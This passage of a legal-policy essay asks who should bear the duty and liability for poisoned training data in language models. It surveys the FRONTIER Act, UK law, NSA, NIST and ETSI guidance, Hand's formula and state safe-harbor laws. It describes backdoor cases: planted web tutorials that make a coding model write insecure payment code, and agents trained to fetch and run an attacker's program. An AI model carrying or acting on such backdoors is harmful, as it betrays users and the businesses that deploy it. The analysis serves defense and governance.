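The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create national rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill follows much of California's approach but drops the requirement that interference with the weights injure someone. Under the July text, a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights (exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems). The developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

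Poisoning through public data probably would not count as an unauthorized modification. The person who planted the payment tutorials never touched the weights; the developer's own training software changed them, in training the developer had authorized. A government lawyer could reply that the developer authorized the training but not the backdoor. On that reading, however, any unwanted behavior that a model learned from its data would also be an unauthorized modification, and developers would have to report many ordinary faults.

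The definition may not even cover a break-in. If an intruder replaced training files on the developer's storage server, the access would be unauthorized, but the intruder would have changed data, not weights. The developer itself would then train the backdoor into the model. It is hard to see why the law should treat this differently from editing the weights directly, and a small change to the definition would cover both.

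Poisoning could sometimes lead to one of the bill's three other kinds of critical incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. The first has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as California's law, and the model must also have done something on a list that includes helping with certain weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The payment backdoor would not qualify, because a human thief used the flaw and the losses would almost certainly be too small. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained to download and run an attacker's program are more likely to qualify, because the damage might reach $1 billion if a popular agent did this on thousands of companies' computers at once.

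The bill's preventive duties have a similar gap. Large developers, which the bill defines as having more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to write, publish and follow a risk framework. The framework's cybersecurity section would have to cover "nonpublic model weights". The framework would also have to incorporate widely accepted practices for reducing risk, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements by regulation. The department could plausibly use that power to require precautions against poisoning, at least where poisoning might contribute to a catastrophe.

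The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the cost-benefit test in Wyndham, but it weighs the benefits of the whole model instead of the cost of a safeguard. The Wyndham test is a better standard of care for poisoning, because under the bill an extremely useful model could pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap check on the training data.

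The U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who chose to take part, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. Injured people could not sue a developer under the bill. The bill would protect the outside organization from claims over a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

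The bill would also stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. That would override much of the California and New York laws. But the bill would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which appear to include negligence law, so the shoppers' lawsuit would probably survive. A state might even be able to require developers to screen their data, since data security is not one of the three areas, but developers would probably challenge such a law in court.

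Congress has not passed the bill. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. On 1 December, Trahan, who introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, wrote that she was still updating it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

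Trahan's revision would require developers to report near misses as well as critical incidents. That could be useful in poisoning cases, because a developer may find a backdoor before anyone uses it. But if an incident is still defined by unauthorized interference with weights, a poisoned dataset might not count as a near miss either.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. According to Penningtons, existing regulators, such as those for data protection, financial services and competition, apply five principles from a 2023 government policy paper. One principle, "safety, security and robustness", could easily include resistance to poisoning. But the principles are policy, and a regulator can penalize a company only under the laws it already enforces. A developer whose model was outside those laws could ignore the principles without a direct legal penalty.

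The UK's version of the GDPR is the most developed of these laws. Penningtons says that it applies to an entire dataset if the dataset mixes personal and other data, which would include almost any large collection of web pages. Even then, the shoppers would have the same difficulty as under the EU's version, because their details were never in the training set.

The UK may pass a more general security law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in committee in the House of Commons when Penningtons wrote in early 2026. The bill would extend the UK's 2018 rules on network security to more organizations, including companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. Those rules require proportionate measures against security risks, and they define security to include the integrity of data. Penningtons thinks the bill could affect AI supply chains, but it would cover a developer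 only if the developer belonged to one of the regulated groups. Training a model would not be enough.

For now, a British victim would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence or contract law. UK developers that serve European customers must also follow the EU's AI Act, which may do more than domestic law to make them consider poisoning.

### Where the duty to prevent poisoning falls

| Law | Who must comply | Treatment of poisoned data | Status |
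|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Implied by rules on errors and origin | Same dates as Article 15 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Implied by testing and security duties | Applies now |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Named only in the preamble | Mostly from December 2027 |
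| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Absent from the security duty, which covers weights | Applies now |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Absent from the security duty, which covers weights | Applies from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Absent, though regulations could add it | Proposal |
| UK regulators' principles | Companies that existing laws already cover | Implied by "security and robustness" | Policy, not statute |

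The only binding text that names poisoning applies to companies that build high-risk systems, and these companies often cannot see the training data of the models they use. Developers of general-purpose models have that data, but their duties mention poisoning vaguely or not at all. In the payment example, a general-purpose coding model learns from public web pages and the result is an ordinary financial loss. Nobody has a clear statutory duty to stop that attack at its source.

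Developers may argue that lawmakers considered AI security and chose to protect only the weights, so courts should not add a duty over training data. The Pennsylvania justices rejected a similar argument about notification laws in Dittman. The argument is also weak here because SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophes, which do not include losses like the shoppers'. Article 15(5) would not bind an American court, but a plaintiff could cite it to show that poisoning was a recognized danger and that at least one legislature thought companies could reasonably act against it.

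## What would reasonable care over training data require?

Few statutes tell developers how to guard against poisoned data, so a court hearing a negligence claim would have to work out most of the standard of care itself. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats this as an open problem and quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who found it "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI. The court could still draw on advice about poisoning published by several governments, and on the established methods that negligence law and the FTC use to decide whether a company should have taken a precaution.

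### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that publishers of datasets that are lists of web addresses attach a fingerprint to every item. Users should check the fingerprints when they download the data and discard anything that doesn't match. They should then keep the data in a digitally signed database that records every change. If the database fails its signature check when a training run begins, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

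The advice is vaguer for pages that a crawler collects, which have no trusted original. The agencies suggest trusting material only when it appears on many different sites. They expect developers of large models to make every effort to filter out malicious data, but they call this "a best-effort endeavor" and think it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They also say that an organization without the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it until a better system of trust exists. That would rule out such data for many small developers.

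The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) accepts that developers will use public data and will probably discover any poisoning only after training, "if at all". It therefore focuses on record-keeping. The code requires developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date of collection. Compliance with the whole code is voluntary.

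The European standards body ETSI repeats these provisions almost word for word in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which national standards organizations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. Both texts also require developers to check and clean their data, and to do so again when revising a model in response to user feedback.

NIST (2025) recommends fingerprint checks, access controls, provenance records and filtering in its guide to attacks on AI. It warns that finding poison in a large collection "may be very difficult", and advises companies to design their applications as though the model were untrustworthy. A draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), came out on 9 November and concentrates on AI agents. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

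NIST is also writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) outlined one for predictive systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It suggests giving each training program its own identity and access only to the datasets it needs, and it proposes controls on data provenance and integrity. The overlay for AI developers would be more useful in a poisoning case, but NIST doesn't plan to finish the series until 2027. In October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the developer overlay as a proposal. (An executive order in September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST says companies can adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. NIST also released a broader document,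 the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

These agencies largely agree that a developer should know where its data came from, limit who can change it, check it for tampering and test the model. They are specific about fingerprints and records, but none of them says which screening method to use or what share of the poisoned data a filter should catch. A developer that ran only a simple spam filter could therefore claim to have done some "sanitisation".

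Some of the official advice is also out of date. The NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in a model's performance may indicate an attack, but a backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. A court should treat official guidance as good evidence of what developers knew, but not as proof that a recommended measure works.

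### Hand's formula

None of this guidance tells a developer how much to spend. The best-known legal test for that comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another of Judge Learned Hand's harbor cases. A barge carrying government flour broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The employee responsible for it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand held that the barge's owner shared the blame, because it should have had someone aboard during working hours. He wrote that a company is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

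*B* < *P* × *L*.

A precaution usually reduces a risk without eliminating it, so its cost should be weighed against the expected loss it prevents. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a poisoning attack that would cost the public $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. Checking the provenance of data before training costs $50,000 a year and halves the chance of an attack. This prevents $100,000 in expected losses a year, so reasonable care requires it. A program that screens every document costs $3 million and cuts the chance by a fifth. It prevents only $40,000 in expected losses, so the developer can leave it out.

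The table repeats the calculation for a loss of $1 billion. The break-even chance is the yearly probability at which each precaution would just pay for itself.

| | Provenance check | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Cut in the chance of an attack | One half | One fifth |
| Saving if the loss is $20 million | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Saving if the loss is $1 billion | $5 million | $2 million |
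| Break-even chance for $20 million | 0.5% | 75% |
| Break-even chance for $1 billion | 0.01% | 1.5% |

Even with $1 billion at stake, the screening program costs more than it saves. If the yearly chance were 2% instead of 1%, the program would save $4 million and the developer would have to run it. If the chance were 0.1%, even the provenance check would fail the test for a $20 million loss, because it would save only $10,000. Precautions also overlap, so a developer that has already halved the risk with the provenance check would save only half as much by adding the screening program.

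Nobody can yet say whether the true probability is 0.1%, 1% or 2%. There is no widely known case of a poisoned commercial language model from which to calculate a rate, and past cases might not help much anyway. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* explains that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if users would trigger it by accident only one time in a million. Attackers also change their methods when defenses improve, so the claim that a check halves the risk is also a guess. Two honest experts could therefore give estimates that lead to opposite verdicts.

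Security specialists often avoid this problem by planning for the worst case, which is sensible when designing a system but would be a poor test of negligence. The worst case for a popular model is so bad that almost any precaution would seem worth its cost, and a developer would be liable for nearly every successful attack.

A court could instead calculate the chance of an attack at which a precaution breaks even, then ask whether the real chance is plausibly higher. With $1 billion at stake, the provenance check is worthwhile if an attack would otherwise happen more than once in 10,000 years, and few experts would deny that attacks are that likely. The screening program breaks even at about one attack in 67 years, and whether attacks are that likely is much more open to dispute. Hand's formula therefore gives a clear answer when a precaution is very cheap or very expensive relative to the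 risk, but helps much less in between.

The loss in the formula includes everyone's losses, not just the developer's. Screening a pretraining dataset costs the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people use the model, so the developer of a popular model has to do more. The UK government instead lets companies that deploy AI consider the cost of a control in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". Negligence law doesn't let a company decide how much risk strangers should tolerate, though it may accept a risk to itself.

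### A standard without agreement on best practice

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi supports negligence claims against developers because they focus on the conduct of the people who build AI. But Choi doubts that an ordinary reasonableness standard works when experts disagree deeply. People have tried and failed for years to define reasonable software development, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. NIST's general framework for AI risk has not solved the problem, since it names broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment".

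Choi therefore suggests judging developers by customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers. Under this standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, and following a respectable minority approach is enough to avoid liability. But there may be no established practice for guarding against poisoning. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* notes that a developer can shift liability away from itself by pointing to the lack of a settled best practice.

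Choi also supplies the best reply, which is that some conduct is so plainly unacceptable that a court can condemn it without choosing between schools of thought. The FTC and the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, have begun to list the worst practices in cybersecurity, and Choi wants a similar list for AI. Experts who disagree about how to screen 10 trillion tokens can still agree that a developer shouldn't let every employee edit its training files.

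Such a floor would avoid much of the trouble in the LabMD case, where the judges worried about equally qualified experts disagreeing over whether a reasonable program needed measure *x*. If *x* is on a short list of basic precautions, an expert will struggle to argue that it is unnecessary. But a developer could win a case by doing only the minimum, even if it could have done more at a modest cost. Courts would need to raise the floor as research improves, much as the FTC has adjusted its view of good password practice.

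### Which precautions belong on the list

The FTC usually argues that a danger was public knowledge, that a cheap fix was available, and that earlier cases had warned companies about the problem. None of these arguments requires an exact probability, so they work well for identifying the minimum standard of care. No FTC complaint has yet concerned poisoned training data, but the Wyndham judges thought an official guidebook could help put a company on notice. Guidance from the NSA, the UK and NIST could do the same for developers.

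The table shows how the three arguments apply to the main defenses. "High-stakes" means uses in which a wrong output could injure someone or cause very large losses in total, such as medical advice or agents that run commands on companies' computers.

| Precaution | Known danger? | Cheap, available fix? | Prior warning? | When to require it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits and logs for stored data | Yes | Yes | FTC cases and official guidance | Now |
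| Fingerprint checks on listed files | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Official guidance | Now |
| Reviewed copies of edited sites | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Official guidance | Now |
| Records of source and date | Yes | Yes | Official guidance | Now |
| Duplicate removal and basic filtering | Yes | Yes | Official guidance | Now |
| Tests of guessable triggers | Yes | Yes | FTC cases on poor testing | Now |
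| Limits and fresh tests for user feedback | Yes, from real attacks | Yes | Official guidance | Now |
| A way to report poison, and a response plan | Yes | Yes | FTC cases and official guidance | Now |
| Screening every document with a language model | Yes | Only for larger budgets | General advice to filter | High-stakes uses |
| Automatic checks on the model's answers | Yes | In some fields | General advice to distrust models | High-stakes uses |
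| Backdoor scanners for smaller models | Yes | Yes, but new | Little | High-stakes uses |
| Backdoor scanners for the largest models | Yes | Unproven | Little | Not yet |
| Influence estimates and special removal training | Yes | No | Little | Not yet |
| Deep partition aggregation | Yes | No | General advice to combine models | Not yet |

Access control is the easiest case, since the FTC has faulted companies over it for years and a training dataset is another valuable file. The duty to check fingerprints is nearly as clear, because a developer that downloads pictures from an old list without using the available fingerprints is ignoring an attack that can cost as little as $60. However, the NSA's advice to discard every mismatch seems too strict, because resizing a picture also changes its fingerprint. A developer could reasonably keep a mismatched picture after screening it separately.

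Keeping records of sources also costs little. A crawler already has the address of each page and the time it copied it. If a record takes up 200 bytes, records for 6 billion documents would need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But a plaintiff may find it hard to win a case over missing records alone, since records would not have kept the planted pages out of the model. They matter most to people harmed after someone reported the attack, because the developer could have used them to find the poison. A regulator, however, can object to poor recordkeeping before anyone is hurt.

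Training on users' feedback deserves caution despite its small scale, because people have already attacked systems that learn this way. NIST describes attackers who sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that type of ransomware. Even a company that updates its model every few hours can limit how much any one account contributes and rerun its automatic tests before each release.

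Testing should cover the triggers that a competent person would think of. For a coding model, these include the names of popular software libraries. If the attacker in the payment example had chosen a well-known library, a developer that never tested for such names would fall below the minimum standard of care. The developer would have a better defense if the library were obscure.

Basic filtering should be a minimum duty because developers already do it, but the duty can only require a serious attempt. Having a capable language model read every document is more demanding. With a mid-sized judge model, it would add roughly 5% to the computing needed to train a large model. That extra computing is reasonable when a mistake could kill someone. It is probably also reasonable for a popular coding model, whose flaws can spread to thousands of apps, because under Hand's formula the total loss matters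 even if each shopper loses little.

It is hardest to say whether reasonable care requires scanning models for backdoors. Choi says that a reasonable AI modeler would not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially before it is well established in practice, but The T.J. Hooper shows that a court may require a new device before an industry adopts it. The device in that case was a tug's radio, which was cheap and fairly reliable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so a hospital supplier fine-tuning a model of that size has little reason not to run it. The evidence doesn't yet support requiring scans of the largest models. According to NIST, some earlier detection methods require training thousands of extra models, which no court is likely to consider cheap.

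The last rows of the table also show why official advice is not enough alone. The NSA and its partners recommend combining several models so that poison affects only some of them, but deep partition aggregation, the version with a mathematical guarantee, is impractical for a large language model. Ordinary safety training needs no separate rule, because developers already do it and it doesn't remove backdoors reliably enough to excuse skipping other precautions.

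A developer that knows about a particular backdoor no longer has to guess how likely one is. It should promptly block the trigger and warn customers, since both cost little. Whether it must also withdraw or retrain the model depends on how dangerous the backdoor is and whether the block works. A developer could reasonably postpone an expensive retraining if the backdoor produces gibberish, but not if it still gives dangerous medical advice whenever someone rephrases the blocked trigger.

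### Who should take which precautions

Developers that train on web-scale data should have the broadest duty, because they choose the sources and are the only ones who can screen them. The NSA and its partners want them to describe their filters to customers and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. ETSI requires developers to tell deployers about threats the developers cannot resolve. In a useful warning, the developer would say that it can't rule out backdoors in generated code and that customers should run a security check. Customers would not know what to look for if the developer warned only that the model may make mistakes.

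Data vendors are better placed to know who wrote or collected the material they sell, so they should supply source records and fingerprints, and screen the work of their own contractors. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a certificate that the data is free from known compromise. Because the certificate covers only known compromise, a vendor that never looked for poison could sign it honestly. A developer should ask what checks the vendor performed and repeat some of them on a sample.

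Choi warns that AI companies might avoid liability by treating the people who compile and clean their datasets as independent contractors. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but often not for a contractor's. A developer would still be responsible for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor, and the FTC has faulted companies for that. Without that responsibility, a developer could save money and reduce its liability by outsourcing the work that most needs care.

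The UK code treats anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, including a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Such a company can't inspect the original training data, and NIST notes that a backdoor may survive fine-tuning. But its own dataset is usually small enough to screen completely. ETSI requires it to rerun evaluations on the model it plans to use, so it can't rely on the publisher's results alone. Under both the UK code and ETSI's requirements, a company that deploys a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier existed.

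Publishers of open weights should test more thoroughly before release, because they can't get the copies back. ETSI requires them to release fingerprints of the model's components, which take almost no effort to produce and let users detect an altered copy. If someone else retrains the model and it then behaves very differently, Choi thinks the original developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument should fail if the backdoor was already in the published weights.

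Many publishers of open models are individuals or small groups. Choi says the law would expect an unpaid hobbyist to know what any reasonably prudent AI modeler knows. Being short of money is no excuse under Hand's formula either. But a model with few users can usually do less total damage, so most hobbyists would have to meet the floor but not run a $3 million screening program.

Deployers can't examine the training data, but they can limit what a poisoned model is able to do. ETSI requires them to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. If a company's coding agent couldn't download and run programs from unfamiliar websites, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would do much less harm. ETSI also requires deployers to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analyzing the logs for unexpected behavior.

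In the payment example, the shopping company should have tested the code before shipping it. Failing to confirm the server's identity is a well-known flaw, and automatic tools can find many such flaws whether a person or a model wrote the code. A jury could therefore find the company careless. But the developer sells its model to thousands of businesses and can expect some of them to skip the test, so the company's mistake should reduce but not eliminate the developer's share of the blame.

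## Should following a recognized standard protect a developer from liability?

A developer that checks its files, screens its documents and tests for likely triggers could still spend years in court arguing about whether it did enough. A safe harbor reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions, so they know in advance what they need to do. Several states have safe harbors for data breaches, and lawmakers have proposed similar ones for AI.

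### Three designs for data breaches

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a law firm's guide to the state laws, groups them by the protection they give a qualifying company. Some states offer an affirmative defense, which the company must raise and prove. Others bar class actions or limit damages.

| State | In force since | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
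| Ohio | 2018 | Follow a written security program based on a recognized framework | Defense to tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah | 2021 | Much the same | Defense to claims over security, breach response or notification |
| Iowa | 2023 | Much the same | Defense to tort claims over a data breach |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Use "reasonable safeguards" and report breaches | Defense to lawsuits under the state's breach law, and no civil penalties |
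| Tennessee | 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and willful misconduct | No class actions |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and willful misconduct | No class actions |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Follow a program based on a recognized framework | No punitive damages, except for gross negligence or worse |
| Texas | 2025 | Follow such a program and have fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |

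The affirmative defense costs victims the most, because a company that proves it pays nothing on the claims it covers. Connecticut and Texas remove only punitive damages, so victims can still recover compensation. Punitive damages punish especially bad conduct, and a company with a proper security program would seldom owe them anyway.

Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies whether or not they have a security program, so companies there have no new reason to adopt one. That protection is substantial because a ban on class actions can stop most claims over small losses. Oklahoma's defense depends on whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, which the two sides would have argued about even without the law.

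The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* is more specific: the program must reasonably conform to a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls or the ISO 27000 standards. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its program. The law also takes account of the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. This flexibility makes the law less certain, since experts can disagree about whether a program "reasonably conforms" much as they can about whether it was reasonable. According to the Ohio State Bar Association, the act does not set a minimum standard, so a company isn't liable merely for lacking a program.

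There is little public evidence that these laws have improved security or that companies regularly win cases with them. Either effect would be hard to observe. Large companies operate in many states, so comparing breaches in Ohio and its neighbors would reveal little about Ohio's law. To prove the defense, a company usually has to present evidence about its security program, and most breach cases end before that stage. Crowell & Moring suggests that a qualifying company may get a better early settlement. If so, the laws may mainly reduce what victims receive in settlements, without producing rulings on what good security requires.

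### Why Ohio's defense would probably not cover a poisoned model

Ohio's defense applies to claims that poor security led to a "data breach". The Ohio Revised Code defines this as unauthorized access to and acquisition of computerized data. The breach must compromise the security or confidentiality of personal information the company owns or licenses, and create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud.

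In the payment example, the attacker published tutorials on the web and the developer's crawler copied them. Nobody entered the developer's systems or took anything, and the tutorials contained no personal information. Even if the attacker had broken in and replaced training files, they would have changed data rather than acquired it. The law requires a program to guard against threats to the "integrity" of information, but only personal information. A developer could therefore follow a listed framework fully and still have no defense to the shoppers' claim.

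The company that sold the shopping app might be better protected. If the thief intercepted customers' card details, a court could treat that as a breach of personal information, provided the company owned or licensed the details. The company could then raise the defense in Ohio if it had a qualifying program. The shoppers would have more reason to sue the developer, which has no such protection.

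Adding poisoning to the definition wouldn't be enough. The listed frameworks cover information security in general, and NIST has not finished adapting its controls for AI developers. A developer could qualify by protecting its customer records well, even if it trained on unscreened web pages.

### How California's safe harbor disappeared

California's SB 813 shows how hard it is to agree on a safe harbor for AI. The March 2025 version would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

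The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that this came close to total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis also noted that Fathom, the nonprofit sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

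The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. By May, the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to present evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have helped developers much less than it sounds.

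Even this weaker protection was later dropped. The bill stalled in 2025, and that October Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios (*Bill spotlight*) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version whose provisions include no presumption, although the attached cost estimate still mentions one.

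The legislative analyses do not explain the removal, but opposition to the legal shield is a likely reason. The Consumer Attorneys of California and several advocacy groups had attacked it, and the Judiciary Committee's staff had questioned why AI should have a different standard from other technologies. After the removal, TechNet, a technology trade group, continued to oppose the bill and complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives".

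The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179, and Senator McNerney's office says it takes effect on 1 January. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no defense or presumption. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one.

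The law's only sentence about lawsuits makes an audit performed under a standard identified by the scheme "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case claiming that an AI system caused harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists this among amendments that responded to stakeholders' feedback. A developer can tell a jury about its audit, and the jury decides how much it proves. If the audit found weak data controls, the shoppers could presumably use it against the developer.

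Unless the standards go further than the law, an auditor could approve a developer's compliance without examining how it screened the web pages in its training data. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls needed to comply with state law, and California's main security duty for frontier developers protects model weights rather than training data.

### Texas, Colorado and the RISE Act

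Other lawmakers have tied protection to existing standards. Fryc reports in *Incentives or Obligations* that the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives developers and deployers an affirmative defense if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognized framework. The act has been in force since January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so the defense would not help a developer in a negligence suit.

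Colorado's original AI Act required deployers to have a risk management program based on NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001, or an equivalent. Complying with one of these also gave developers and deployers a defense against claims by the attorney general. Fryc says that the state's AI policy working group removed all mention of outside standards when it proposed revisions to the act. The proposal therefore dropped both the requirement to follow those standards and the defense for doing so.

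NIST's framework would be a poor basis for protection against poisoning claims. It is so general that a developer could document a careful process without choosing any particular defense against poisoned data.

In Congress, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and tell professionals about its known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

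The RISE Act assumes that a professional can judge the model's advice. This assumption is often reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but a backdoor is designed to escape notice. If a doctor relied on planted misinformation that the developer had carelessly missed, the patient might lose the claim against the developer and be unable to show that the doctor was careless.

### State bills on verification and training data

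Ohio's House Bill 628 would go much further than California's law. As Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628*, a state-licensed organization could verify that a developer had reduced particular risks to an acceptable level. If a verified model then caused injury or property damage from one of those risks, a court would presume the defendant was not liable.

To overcome this presumption, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The evidence would have to show that the injury resulted from recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks, or failing to carry out corrections. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the bill would defeat many valid negligence claims. But a developer verified only for child safety, for example, would gain no protection from a poisoning claim. The shoppers' claim might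 fall outside the presumption anyway, because they lost money and suffered no physical injury or damage to property.

The bill went to a House committee on 4 February 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). It will lapse if Ohio's legislature does not pass it by the end of December.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont address training data more directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), or SB 3502, would make developers liable for harm caused by careless design. It defines harm to include financial injury, which would help the shoppers. A plaintiff would have to show that a practical alternative design existed, which could include a different choice of training data. The shoppers could therefore argue that the developer should have excluded or screened the planted pages.

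The bill would create a presumption that a product was not defective if the company met conditions that include documented testing in line with industry best practice, mitigation of foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", and a data sheet available to the attorney general. The data sheet must give the sources and volume of the training datasets, state whether they are proprietary, and explain how they serve the product's purpose. It doesn't have to describe how the developer screened them. A developer could satisfy this condition by listing Common Crawl accurately, without removing any malicious pages, though it might then have trouble proving that it had mitigated the risk of poisoning.

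The draft's wording also needs work. The presumption for testing and data sheets refers to a "deployer", although Fryc reads this type of provision as applying to developers. Read literally, another section would require a plaintiff to prove all three of careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) shows that the bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that SB 3502 and a companion bill stayed active after a similar House bill stalled.

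Maryland's House Bill 712 also combines a duty of reasonable care with a presumption in favor of developers that test their products and disclose risks. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Civil Actions* (2026), the attorney general could seek compensation for people harmed by an AI product. This would help in a poisoning case because a state agency could pool many small losses and afford experts. The bill appears to have failed, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action after a hearing on 25 February and the legislature's session ended in April.

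Fryc describes Vermont's H 792 as another bill of this type, with the same kind of data sheet. It was pending in early 2026.

### The case for protection

Supporters of safe harbors mostly argue that developers need certainty. Fathom's *Open Letter The Merits of SB 813*, from scholars who backed the 2025 bill, describes a trade in which developers volunteer for outside assessment and receive some legal protection. Freedman told Axios that certification would create "less risk than the industry standard", though it wouldn't eliminate risk.

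The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, and should not have to accept bad ones. Fryc cites decisions that treat industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence of reasonable care. This gives a developer less certainty than a safe harbor would, because under The T.J. Hooper a court can find that a whole industry failed to take reasonable care. Certainty matters more for poisoning than for most data security, because official guidance on screening is so vague.

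A safe harbor may also encourage companies to invest in security, which was Ohio's stated aim. But protection from lawsuits is valuable only if lawsuits are likely, and victims of poisoning may never discover the cause of their loss. Suppose an attack with a 2% yearly chance would cost the public $1 billion, and victims would recover their losses in one case out of ten. The developer's expected liability is $2 million a year, so complete immunity is worth at most that much. The developer would not buy a $3 million screening program to get it, even if the program cut the risk by a fifth and so saved the public $4 million a year.

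These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. A legislature that wanted expensive precautions would probably have to require them or add another incentive to the safe harbor, such as preference in government contracts. A safe harbor could still be a useful incentive for inexpensive precautions.

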